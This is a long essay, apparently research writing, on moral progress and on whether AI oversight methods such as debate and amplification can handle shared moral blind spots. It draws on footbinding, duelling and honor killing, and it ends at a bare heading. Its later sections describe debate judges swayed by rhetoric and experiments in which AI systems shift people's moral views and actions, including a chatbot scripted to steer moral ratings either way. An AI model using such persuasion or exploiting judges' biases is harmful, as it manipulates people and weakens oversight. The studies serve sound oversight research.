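Amplification splits a hard question into smaller ones and combines the answers, and each of those answers has the same gaps. Suppose someone had used it to decide how quickly France should free the enslaved people in its colonies. The smaller questions might have been whether freed people would take revenge, whether they would keep working, and whether their masters could prepare them for freedom. Condorcet, or a model trained to copy him, would have answered all three with the same fears in mind. Three separate findings would have seemed to support gradual emancipation, though all of them came from one prejudice.

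Asking more people helps only with mistakes they don't share. If nine people each answer wrongly 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong together is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.02

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of nine. The majority errs only about 2% of the time. But if all nine are wrong about the same questions, the majority is wrong whenever any one of them is, and its error rate stays at 20%.

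Real groups probably fall in between. Suppose everyone is wrong about the same tenth of the questions and makes independent mistakes on the rest, so that each person is still wrong 20% of the time. The majority of nine is then wrong about 10% of the time, and adding more people can't bring that below 10%.

An average error rate can also hide where the errors are. Someone who wrongly dismisses animal suffering may answer nearly every other question correctly, and so have a low error rate overall, but still be wrong every time a question about the crate depends on what the sow feels.

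### Letting an opponent overrule the human

A post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to make debate withstand systematic human error. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to prove a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever a human answers a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

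This could help with a moral blind spot. Suppose ε is 1% and fewer than 1% of the questions are about the distress of farm animals. Alice argues that the crate is permissible, and her case depends on the human's answer that a sow's distress counts for little. Bob can mark all such questions and reverse the answers, so Alice loses even though the human agrees with her. The developers don't need to know that the human was wrong about pigs.

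But Bob can do the same if Alice argues that the crate is wrong. He marks the same questions and gives the answer that the sow's distress doesn't matter. Alice then can't prove either statement. This is safer than letting her prove the false one, but the developer still doesn't know whether farms may use the crate. A reader's comment on the post raises a similar worry about debating whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. Bob might overrule every human answer that bears on that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs.

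The fraction also depends on which questions are counted. UK AISI distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters ask. Perhaps only one ordinary question in a thousand concerns farm animals, so someone who gets all of those wrong has an error rate of 0.1% on ordinary questions. But debaters arguing about the crate might ask about little else. If the developers count only the questions asked in debates, most of those questions may fall within the blind spot. The assumption that errors are rare would then be false, and Bob couldn't mark enough questions to correct them.

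A list of all the questions Bob might mark would be far too long, so the post proposes applying his rule with a frozen copy of him, called Cliff, who decides whether to reject each question as it arises. The developers would test Cliff on sample questions to make sure he didn't reject too many. The post acknowledges that Cliff would need to have thought out a lot in advance, which could be very hard.

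In another comment, a reader asks how anyone could set ε by experiment without knowing the correct answers. One suggestion in reply is to compare people's ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. This could work for mistakes in arithmetic or medicine, but it would do little about a moral error that the experts share, just as Condorcet's learning did little for the people he would have kept enslaved. The other suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its work, then lower it slightly. This sets ε by the system's usefulness, and a system can be very useful to people while holding mistaken moral views about pigs.

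On Anderson's historical account, moral errors are more likely when the people answering have power over those they are judging and gain from that power. Developers might therefore let Bob overrule more answers on such questions. But they would first have to recognize the questions on which they themselves stand to gain, and Anderson argues that people with unaccountable power are especially bad at that.

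## What can a correct verdict achieve when a practice survives because everyone expects it?

Even if a judge free of such biases ruled correctly that a practice was wrong, the ruling might change nothing, because people can keep up a practice they already think is wrong. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) describes Chinese footbinding as such a practice. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese people thought it useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly. Anyone who won a debate against footbinding would have told these parents something they already believed.

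When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot in a tight bandage day and night. The pain lasted for years, and perhaps one girl in ten died. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish the practice in 1665 and again in 1847, and failed both times. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect. Then, after about a thousand years, it mostly ended within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. (These figures presumably describe girls growing up at each date, since older women could not get their natural feet back.)

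Mackie treats footbinding as a convention, a practice each person follows because they expect others to. He uses this to explain both why it persisted and why it ended suddenly.

### What it costs to leave alone

Suppose that leaving a daughter's feet unbound is worth 2 to a family, because she is healthy and can walk. But it also harms her chances of marriage, and the harm is 5 times the share of families that still require a bride to have bound feet. Compared with binding, a family's gain from leaving the practice is

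gain = 2 − 5 × (share of families that still require binding)

| Share of families that have left | Gain to a family that leaves |
|---|---|
| 0% | −3 |
| 30% | −1.5 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 100% | 2 |

The first family to leave loses 3, so no family leaves alone. A family gains by leaving only once more than 60% have left, but if all the families leave, each gains 2. Mackie compares the situation to an audience in which everyone is standing. They would all be more comfortable sitting, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

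Suppose a debate convinces every family that natural feet are worth 3 instead of 2. The first family to leave would still lose 2, so nobody changes their behavior. But the debate has lowered the share of families that must leave before others gain by following, to 40%. Mackie therefore advises campaigners to measure their progress by people's attitudes, since a campaign that eventually succeeds may not affect behavior until the convention collapses. The nineteenth-century critics may have persuaded many parents without preventing any footbinding.

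### Why a small group could leave together

In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts. Its members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The missionaries took the idea from the American temperance pledge to give up alcohol.

The pledge worked because of the promise about sons. Suppose 50 families in a district of 1,000 leave the practice. If their daughters have to find husbands across the whole district, 95% of the possible families still require binding, and each family that left loses 2.75. But if the 50 families marry their children to one another, so that nine-tenths of their possible matches are inside the group, only a tenth of those matches require binding and each family gains 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. Each family still comes out ahead if having fewer partners to choose from sets it back by less than 1.5. The group has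 to be large enough to contain suitable husbands, but it can be far smaller than 60% of the district.

Families that only left girls unbound had no such security. *Anti-Footbinding*, a first-hand account by the founder of the Natural Feet Society, describes a place where no good family would let a daughter marry far from home, for fear people would say her parents had sold her. It reports that a Mr. McKee trusted Providence to supply bridegrooms for some unbound girls there when the time came.

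Members also had a reason to recruit, because every new family gave their children more potential spouses. Breaking a public pledge would have damaged a family's honor, and once the group was large enough, families had little temptation to break it. A Chinese anti-footbinding society founded in 1897 and headquartered in Shanghai eventually had 300,000 members.

Mackie's 1996 article recommended the same method against female genital cutting in Africa, which he thought a similar convention sustained. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had invented the pledge without having heard of his theory, and that it was spreading to other villages. His explanation doesn't require parents to be cruel or ignorant. "They do it because they love their daughters," he says in UC San Diego Today's *It Takes a Village or 10*, and he expects them to stop for the same reason.

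### National honor and factory thread

Appiah also explains the end of footbinding by honor, here China's concern for its standing in the world. He holds that people who share an identity share in its honor, so a scholar could feel disgraced by what other Chinese families did. Krause quotes the reformer Kang Youwei telling the emperor that nothing made the Chinese "objects of ridicule" so much as footbinding. According to *Review of The Honor Code*, recent defeats by Japan, Britain and other powers had made the elite eager to restore the nation's honor.

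This accounts for the timing better than the pledge does. Converts had been making pledges since 1874, but the large national societies date from 1895 and 1897. But shame alone could not make an unbound girl marriageable, and Appiah doesn't claim that it could. In Big Think's *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?*, he recommends both connecting the arguments with dishonor and organizing groups committed to the new norm. Harvey's review in International Socialism quotes his description of how unbinding spread down the social scale once educated men wanted unbound wives. Mackie lists the campaign's three methods as education, the pledge, and spreading the news that China was losing face. The two accounts fit together because honor gave elite families a reason to want to stop binding, and the pledge made it safe for them to do so.

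A more serious challenge comes from Hill Gates's survey of Chinese women, which Mackie saw shortly before his article went to press. Her respondents almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. Gates thinks that parents bound girls' feet partly to keep them at sedentary work such as spinning, and stopped when cheap factory goods made the work worthless. *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, her later book with Laurel Bossen, includes one woman's testimony that combines marriage and work as motives. She learned that no family would want her with natural feet, and she also had to spin thread (Stanford University Press, *Excerpt from Chapter One for Bound Feet, Young Hands*).

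How much the work mattered is uncertain. *How moral progress happens*, a review of the rival explanations, reports that Bossen and Gates found the odds of footbinding to be 2.144 times as high for girls who did handwork for income. Another analysis of mostly the same data put the figure at 1.24. In an economic model quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Foot Binding* (2019), both marriage and work matter. Binding brought less advantage in marriage as women gained opportunities of their own, especially after the imperial examinations ended in 1905, and industry raised the cost of keeping women immobile. In the worked example, the first change would lower the 5 and the second would raise the 2.

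Mackie regards Gates's findings as complementary to his own. They may be, but that makes his theory harder to test. He counts the speed of footbinding's decline as evidence that it was a convention, though a district might also have given it up quickly because factory thread arrived.

It is also unclear how much bound feet helped a girl to marry. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) studied 7,314 rural women and reports that two-thirds of them did not marry into a higher-ranking family, and 22% married down. This counts against the idea that binding usually raised a girl's position. It is weaker evidence on whether a girl with natural feet would have fared badly when all her neighbors had bound feet, as the convention account requires. Parents may have been wrong about that too. Mackie calls this sort of belief a belief trap because it is too dangerous to test.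 A mother could find out whether an unbound girl would marry only by risking her own daughter's future. The expectation could therefore have kept the practice going even if it was false.

### When people misjudge what others think

People can be wrong about their neighbors' opinions as well as about the marriage market. Suppose only 30% of families really require a bride with bound feet, but everyone believes that all of them do. Each family expects to lose 3 by giving up footbinding, when it would in fact gain 0.5. Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately hold one opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite. When this is the only problem, accurate information is enough to solve it. But in the original example, every family can know exactly what the others want and still need a pledge.

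It can be hard to tell whether a practice survives because nobody can abandon it alone or because people don't know how many others oppose it. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, in which 60% of the women thought female genital cutting should be abolished and 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. At least 26% of the women must have given both answers. Mackie takes this as a sure sign of a convention that nobody can abandon alone. But the figures don't show whether the students knew how many of the others agreed with them. If they didn't, publishing the survey might have changed some of their plans.

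Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested what accurate information can do. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly decided whether their wives took jobs. Each group had about 30 men from the same part of the city, and on average each man knew half of the others in his group. The men answered anonymously on their phones. They said whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in their group had said yes. The closest guess won a $20 gift card.

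In all, 87% of the men agreed, but on average they guessed that 63% of their group did, and 72% of them guessed too low. The researchers showed a random half of the men how their group had really answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Among the men who had seen the real answers, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who had not.

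The effect seems to have come from correcting the mistake. Among men who had not overestimated the support, the information raised sign-ups from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among those who had guessed too high, sign-ups went from 30.9% to 28.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance. (The difference between the two effects is not statistically significant either, so this is only suggestive.)

Three to five months later, the researchers reached enough of the men by phone to compare 381 of them:

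| What the husband reported about his wife | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Had one | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The first two increases are statistically significant, but the third is not. The wives of informed men were also more likely to have the job service, so the information alone can't explain their applications. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between working from home and a better-paid job in shopping malls. Telling them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women's work raised the share who chose the mall job by 15 percentage points, from 18%.

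Nobody gave the men in Riyadh an argument about women's rights. Some may have changed their minds without one, because a person can treat the opinion of 87% of his neighbors as evidence. The researchers didn't ask for the men's own views again, so they can't rule this out. But most of the men already supported women's work, so Bursztyn and colleagues think the main change was in what the men believed others would accept. A debate on whether women should be allowed to work would have reached a verdict that most of them already held. The accurate figure about their neighbors had more effect, though a false one would presumably have influenced them too.

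People can misjudge how much support one view has without misjudging related views in the same way. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at a university in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment, but it found markedly different patterns on questions about how a mother's job affects her family.

### Three questions about one practice

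We can ask whether a practice is wrong, what one person should do while others continue it, and how everyone could stop together. These questions can have quite different answers. A rule that is better for everyone can be disastrous for those who adopt it alone, as Mackie shows with an example from driving. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, all at once, and benefited. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a religious party told the pious to drive on the right. Several serious accidents followed, and the party withdrew the order within two weeks.

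Suppose Alice and Bob are debating in 1890 whether footbinding is wrong. Bob describes the pain and the deaths. Alice replies, perhaps truthfully, that a girl with natural feet will not find a good husband. If the judge rules for Alice on this ground, the judge has used a fact about what one family can safely do to decide whether the whole practice is acceptable, and training will reinforce the defense of footbinding. If the judge rules for Bob, training will reinforce the case against footbinding, but the model will have learned nothing about how to help a family that already agrees it is wrong.

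Bob might mention a pledge to show that there is an alternative. This helps him only as far as it affects the verdict, so an unworkable plan serves him as well as a good one if the judge can't tell them apart. For example, a pledge that covers daughters but not sons sounds reasonable, even though it wouldn't work.

The verdict that footbinding is wrong doesn't settle what one family should do, either. In the example, a girl is worse off by 3 if her parents are the only ones to abandon the practice. Some people would still say that parents may never do this to a child, whatever the neighbors do. If the same AI system advises every family in the district, it can give each the prudent answer, which is to bind, and so help keep them all in a practice they would be better off without.

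Supporters of debate can rightly reply that we could ask the debaters all three questions. A person using amplification could also make each question a separate branch of the tree. But a judge who knows enough to answer one question may know far too little to answer the others.

| Question | What the judge would need to know |
|---|---|
| Is footbinding wrong? | What it does to girls, and how much that matters against its supposed benefits |
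| What should one family do while others continue? | Which families the daughter could marry into, how many of them insist on bound feet, and what her life would be like if she did not marry |
| How could all stop together? | Whose children marry whom, what families privately think, how many would have to join a pledge, and whether they would keep it |

The third question suits debate better than the first in one respect, because much of it is factual, and in experiments debate has helped people most when it supplied facts they lacked. Researchers could eventually check the judges' verdicts against whether the members' children found husbands and wives. But the answer would come too late for training, since a girl whose parents joined a pledge when she was six would not marry for many years.

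The debaters may lack the facts too. The men in Riyadh misjudged the opinions of people from their own part of the city, many of whom they knew. An AI system that learned about a community from what its members say in public would probably make the same mistake, because pluralistic ignorance distorts what people say in public. Two such debaters could agree that nearly every family favors footbinding, and the judge would have no dispute to decide. Proposing an anonymous survey of the families would be better than arguing either side, but a judge can reward that proposal only if the rules allow an answer other than yes or no.

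Coordination also fits poorly with the formal theory's assumption that every question has a fixed correct answer. In the example, families can settle into universal binding or none, depending on what they expect each other to do. "Will the other families join?" may therefore have no answer that is independent of the verdict. If the families trust the judge, they could join after a ruling that most will join, or stay out after a ruling that few will. Either verdict would then prove correct, so a supervisor who checked it against the outcome would find no error, even if the girls' feet were still bound.

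## When is a moral change justified if argument did not bring it about?

A moral change is justified when there is good reason to think it is a change for the better. The people who changed need not have had that reason themselves, and gentlemen who gave up duelling for fear of ridicule probably didn't. The success of a change does not justify it, even if everyone later approves, because a pledge that helps families abandon a cruel custom together could also help them keep one.

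A judge brings moral views to a debate and probably didn't reason their way to most of them, so supervisors need to know when such views are justified. If the views came from a process that tends to correct mistakes, a supervisor has some grounds for relying on them.

### Wei Dai's demand for philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, holds that the only true form of moral progress is careful philosophical reasoning about what our values should be, what morality consists of and where our present beliefs are wrong. He asks how we could know that a change was for the better if it came about in any other way. He suspects that most other moral change comes from status games, in which people compete to look virtuous and so amplify more or less random parts of what humans care about.

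A moral change that argument did not bring about is easier to judge in hindsight than while it is happening. We can examine the arguments about duelling now, whatever made gentlemen stop. Dai may mean only that someone must check a change by reasoning before we call it progress, and the end of duelling can pass that test. Or he may mean that reasoning must have caused the change. The first requirement is much more plausible, because the second would force him to deny that the end of duelling was progress even though careful reasoning condemns duelling.

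But even the weaker requirement assumes that careful reasoning is reliable. Dai accepts that moral philosophers play a status game of their own, and a philosopher can presumably win status with a clever argument for a false conclusion. Tam points out that moral reasoning helped people rationalize racism and the Holocaust rather than preventing them. Dai could reply that such reasoning was not careful, but he would then need a way to recognize careful reasoning that doesn't depend on whether he likes its conclusion.

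*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that people make norms by enacting and enforcing them together, and that philosophers do not discover them. On this view, no philosopher can change a norm alone, however sound the argument, and one who claims to have proved what a norm should be has only made a proposal that others may turn down. This fairly describes what it takes to change a norm, but people can turn down a good proposal, as most slaveholders did when Quakers proposed giving up their slaves.

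A non-cognitivist, who thinks moral claims are neither true nor false, objects to Dai on different grounds. This critic compares moral questions with the question of how many people live in Sweden. That question is also ambiguous until we decide exactly where the border runs and when a fetus becomes a person, but then we can count. To settle what our values should be, we would have to define "should", and people who disagree about values will also disagree about that definition. Defining the terms of that dispute would raise the same problem. The critic concludes that somebody eventually has to choose arbitrarily, so moral questions have no single right resolution for philosophers to approach.

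Dai replies that non-cognitivism is plausible but uncertain, and that finding out whether it is true also takes careful philosophical reasoning. This is a good reason to keep doing philosophy, but it doesn't show that philosophy will find one answer. If the critic is right, there is nothing for Dai's standard of progress to measure.

Some moral changes can be justified even if the objection holds. For example, a person does not need to define "should" to see that the just-war defense of slavery rested on a false claim. People can also find that a practice violates standards they already hold. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that moral progress does not require mind-independent moral facts and takes place mainly in institutions rather than in individual heads. If so, a community might have good reason to prefer its new rules to its old ones even though another community could reasonably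 choose different rules.

### Trusting the process

Pragmatists judge whether a moral change is justified by how people arrived at it. Anderson asks whether the process corrected the biases of the powerful. Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, describes an ideal conversation, which *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines in detail. Everyone the decision might affect takes part, has the best available information, and regards the others with sympathy and as equals. Someone first complains of a situation, the others agree that it is urgent, and they try out proposals until all can endorse one. The change counts as progress if people would keep it however long such conversations continued.

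*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* interprets Kitcher's view as a claim about what moral progress is. On this reading, there is no separate moral truth for the participants in Kitcher's conversation to miss. The conversation resembles a fair lottery, where the right winner is whoever's ticket is drawn, rather than a criminal trial, where the jury can be wrong about whether the defendant committed the crime.

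This is a problem when nobody complains. Suppose all the women in a society accept that education is not for them. The conversation never starts, so by Kitcher's standard nothing has gone wrong. He wants societies to review such restrictions periodically even without complaints, but *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* finds nothing in the procedure itself that could require this. A pragmatist must either bring in a standard from outside the conversation or accept that people who never hear a complaint do no wrong by carrying on. The paper leans towards the second view, on the grounds that people almost always need someone else to point out a moral problem. That may be true, but it is a poor excuse for keeping sows in crates, because sows cannot make a moral complaint.

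The historical support for the ideal conversation is also partly circular. Kitcher looks for its rules in cases that he already regards as clear progress, such as abolition and the women's movement, so he trusts the cases before he trusts the procedure. None of these cases fully met his conditions. For example, most enslaved people had no equal part in the British campaign against slavery. A supervisor could still use the conditions as a guide to where mistakes are likely, without believing that they define moral progress.

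### Reasons that belong to a group

Tam agrees with Anderson that people need moral reasoning that corrects for power, but she claims it is not enough, because unjust social norms can obstruct progress even when people already know what is right. Changing those norms also takes a kind of collective reasoning she calls "We"-reasoning.

Tam follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who thinks a social norm rests on a joint commitment. Members of a group predict that the others will conform, but they also think the others ought to, and that they owe it to the others to conform themselves. In Mackie's account of footbinding, by contrast, a family conforms to protect a daughter's prospects. Tam's example is someone alone with a plastic bottle who hesitates to throw it in the ordinary trash, even though nobody would know.

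Tam's account explains some cases that self-interest can't. Under segregation in the American South, many restaurants and hotels refused Black customers although serving them would have made money. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Tam says the owners had no moral commitment to discrimination, but other whites expected them to discriminate and would have thought them disloyal or greedy for serving Black customers. Some of these businesses later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which freed them from that expectation by forbidding everyone to discriminate.

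In "We"-reasoning, members of a group tell other members why a practice fails to express what the group stands for. Tam thinks British abolitionists succeeded this way. Both sides claimed to defend British freedom, which the slave traders understood as the freedom to trade and own property, and the abolitionists as freedom from arbitrary power. Granville Sharp, a founder of the abolition society, had helped bring a case in which the judge, Lord Mansfield, ruled against a slave owner who wanted to ship a fugitive back to the colonies. The public took the ruling to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law. Abolitionists could then call the planters "colonials" and slavery a national sin.

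Tam says Britons knew that slavery was evil long before the campaign, but she also quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that even enemies of arbitrary power had never questioned the justice of slavery. If Bisset was right, many Britons still had to learn that slavery was wrong.

What moved Britons also differed from what justified the change. "British freedom" could support either side, and Mansfield's ruling made one interpretation more authoritative without making it morally better. Tam largely accepts this. She says that without the moral case against slavery, Britons might have had no reason to reconsider British honor. She also says that Mansfield would not have ruled as he did if slave resistance had not taught whites to see the enslaved as persons. She concedes that people outside a group lack the standing to challenge its shared commitments, however badly those commitments treat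 them. If every member is ignorant or afraid, nothing inside the group will start a change.

Kumar and May would find more justification in the spread of a norm, because they count social proof as a form of reasoning. Whether it should count depends on how the others made up their minds. If 500 gentlemen each thought about duelling and gave it up, their agreement is considerable evidence, but if 499 of them just copied the first, it is worth little more than his opinion. Even when researchers measure a shift towards the group's view, it can be hard to interpret. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) recorded people's verdicts and confidence before and after they saw social information, and warns against treating either as a direct measure of moral conviction.

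### Honor on both sides

Honor is a harder case than any of these because it sustained duelling for centuries before helping to end it, and it still leads families to kill. *The Honor Code* describes the killing of Samia Sarwar, a law student from a prominent family in Peshawar, Pakistan. Her husband had abused her, and her parents let her leave him but refused to allow a divorce, which would have dishonored the family. In 1999 she fled to Lahore and hired a lawyer, Hina Jilani. Her mother came to Jilani's office, supposedly to hand over the divorce papers, and brought a man who shot Sarwar dead.

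Sarwar had a legal right to seek a divorce, and murder was illegal. Almost all qualified interpreters of Islam regard honor killing as contrary to their religion. Yet only four senators supported a resolution condemning her family. At the time, the law allowed a victim's heirs to waive the punishment, and according to Pakistan's National Commission on the Status of Women, Sarwar's brother waived it for their parents. A United Nations report in 2000 estimated that relatives killed as many as 5,000 women and girls a year in the name of honor.

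As with duelling, law and religion were on one side and honor was on the other. The strength of people's feelings about honor is therefore no evidence of whether they are right. Appiah himself told Princeton Alumni Weekly, in *How to stamp out evil*, that honor is separate from morality and may or may not agree with it. He wants reformers to change what people honor. Jilani's sister Asma Jahangir, also a human rights lawyer, asked what sort of honor it was to open fire on an unarmed woman. Appiah thinks this was the right response because it used her opponents' concern for honor against the killing.

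His second method is collective shaming, in which campaigners show their fellow citizens how a practice looks to the rest of the world. In 2006, after years of pressure from activists inside and outside the country, Pakistan's parliament abolished a rule that required a woman who reported a rape to produce four male witnesses. But shaming can also lead people to defend a custom because foreigners attack it. It also works through reputation, which Krause distinguishes from honor proper, and foreigners can ridicule a country for a good practice as well as a bad one.

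People need something other than honor to decide which practices honor should support. Appiah seems to give different views in two interviews of how far argument can settle this. In Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he doubts that moral exhortation will end honor killing. In Big Think's *Using Honor to End Honor Killings*, he says that anyone who wants to change an honor code must first insist that what it requires is wrong. The two statements are compatible if moral reasons determine what a campaign tries to change and honor provides most of the motivation to change it.

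Suppose, with invented numbers, that reformers take up 100 causes, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that shaming campaigns succeed half the time for both kinds. They produce 40 changes for the better and 10 for the worse, so the odds that a successful campaign had a right cause are 4 to 1, the same as before the campaigns. All the warrant comes from how the reformers chose their causes. If shaming works better for wrong causes, perhaps because they flatter the majority, it lowers the odds. With success rates of 30% for right causes and 60% for wrong ones, it produces 24 good changes and 12 bad ones, or odds of 2 to 1.

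So for Appiah, moral reasons still decide whether a change is justified, though people need not arrive at them through debate. Reformers might choose well because they have listened to the women concerned or seen what the practice does. Not everyone who changes needs to understand the reasons. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *In Defence of Honour*, Appiah says he would rather people stopped for the wrong reasons than did not stop. He is surely right about killing. But someone deciding which moral views to build into an AI system cannot treat a view's popularity as a substitute for the reasons behind it, even when the view is correct.

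### Four tests

The positions above suggest four tests for a moral change. They are a synthesis, and none of these writers proposes them as a set.

- Would the same mechanism have worked as well for the opposite conclusion? This is Dai's worry about status games in a form that people can sometimes check. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) includes a script for a chatbot that steers people's moral ratings in whatever direction its instructions assign. The fact that such a chatbot has moved someone is no evidence that they moved the right way.
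- Does the new view survive learning how it arose? A bad origin doesn't refute a view, and *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* warns that assuming so is the genetic fallacy. What matters is whether people who know the origin still have good reasons for the view.
- Could those affected contest the change? Anderson and Kitcher both give this great weight, since the people a practice harms often know things that others have missed.
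- Can people reverse the change if it proves to be a mistake? Reversible changes need less evidence beforehand. Nobody should want the abolition of slavery to be easy to undo, but people should remain free to reexamine even that.

Here is how they apply to the end of duelling, to a campaign of shaming for a bad cause, and to a debate that one side wins by rhetoric:

| Test | End of duelling | Shaming for a bad cause | Debate won by rhetoric |
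|---|---|---|---|
| Would not have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Survives learning how it arose | Passes | Fails | Probably fails |
| Those affected could contest it | Mostly passes | Fails | Usually fails |
| People can reverse it | Passes | Fails for the victims | Passes if someone notices |

Duelling fell out of favor partly because drapers' assistants had taken it up, and the same snobbery could have discredited a harmless custom. But a gentleman who learned that snobbery had shaped his opinion of duelling could still rely on Bacon's and Voltaire's arguments against it. The gentlemen most directly affected had seats in Parliament and access to the newspapers, so they could easily have defended the duel, though their wives and children had less say. The gentlemen could also have gone back to duelling. The end of duelling is therefore justified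 by the old arguments, not by the ridicule.

The reformers' appeal to national and family honor has also been used for a bad cause. After Sarwar's death, the Peshawar chamber of commerce demanded that the authorities punish Jilani and Jahangir for misleading women and damaging Pakistan's image abroad. Several religious leaders declared the two lawyers infidels, and some politicians called the shelter where Sarwar had stayed a den of prostitution. Sarwar's father was president of the chamber, and anyone who learned this would have had reason to discount its indignation. Many of the campaign's supporters might have kept their opinion anyway, out of loyalty to tradition, so the test is what reasons they would still have, not how they would feel. Jilani and Jahangir could answer back, at some risk, but Sarwar was dead and nothing could be reversed for her.

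Suppose Alice defends the sow crate and wins the debate with a moving story about a farmer who would lose his land. His loss matters, but the story moves the judge far more than it should. A developer could check whether the rhetoric would have worked for the other side by having the same model attack the crate before similar judges. If it beats a weaker opponent 70% of the time whichever side it takes, the verdicts reflect its skill and not the merits of the crate. If it wins much more often on one side, that would not show that the merits decided the verdicts, since the judges' prejudice could produce the same result.

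*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI models that learned from moral arguments they had scored themselves. It counts a model as consistent if its verdict stays the same when the order of the options is reversed, and tests validity separately, for example by checking whether the model simply sides with the person telling the story. Training made the models decisive but pliable. A judge like that could give consistent verdicts and still accept Alice's framing of the question.

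The judge may also abandon the verdict after learning that training kept the farmer's story because earlier judges had liked it. Neither the sow nor a real farmer can correct what the debaters say about them. But debate leaves a transcript, unlike most campaigns of ridicule. Reviewers who suspect a mistake can remove the farmer's story from it, give the rest to new judges and see whether the verdict changes.

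## Could AI systems change moral norms through status and shame alone?

Giving a transcript to new judges is a poor check if AI systems have already changed what those judges find shameful. Recent experiments show that AI systems can shift people's moral judgments without giving them good reasons. The experiments below help compare four ways AI systems might change a community's moral norms: flattering or shaming one user, posing as someone the user trusts, simulating a consensus, and giving so many people the same advice that they come to expect different behavior from one another. None of the experiments shows a community's norm changing this way, and none tests an AI system that deliberately shames people.

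### Information or social pressure?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a person. The AI systems moved people's ratings further than every human group did. They moved ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions.

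Most of this lead seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers detected no remaining difference between AI and human persuaders. So social pressure explains little of the AI systems' lead, though it may explain part of the effect that AI and human persuaders share.

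False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, so more information did not mean better reasons. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. Some people may have taken a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, much as the AI judge in the DeepMind experiment favored long criticisms.

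In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat on an unrelated subject. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of facts on donations from the effect of pressure, because the AI system had only one set of instructions. The researchers had told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which suggests that information led people to donate. But people also rated the AI system higher than the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who feel convinced may simply rate everything higher.

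*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports another two experiments, which did compare strategies. AI systems asked people to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. Helping people plan the act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

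Of the other strategies, the two that come closest to status and shame are telling people that they are the kind of person who acts and having them imagine regretting it if they don't. Both produced results within the same narrow range. The difference between 16.2 and 23.7 can't be treated as the effect of social pressure, because even a conversation full of facts includes a request from someone who expects an answer. The results do show that information lacks the special power over what people do that it has over what they think.

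In the petition experiments, the effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. These people resemble the Britons in Brown's history who were horrified by the slave trade but did nothing. So an AI system could change how many people act on a moral view without changing many minds.

### Flattering or shaming one user

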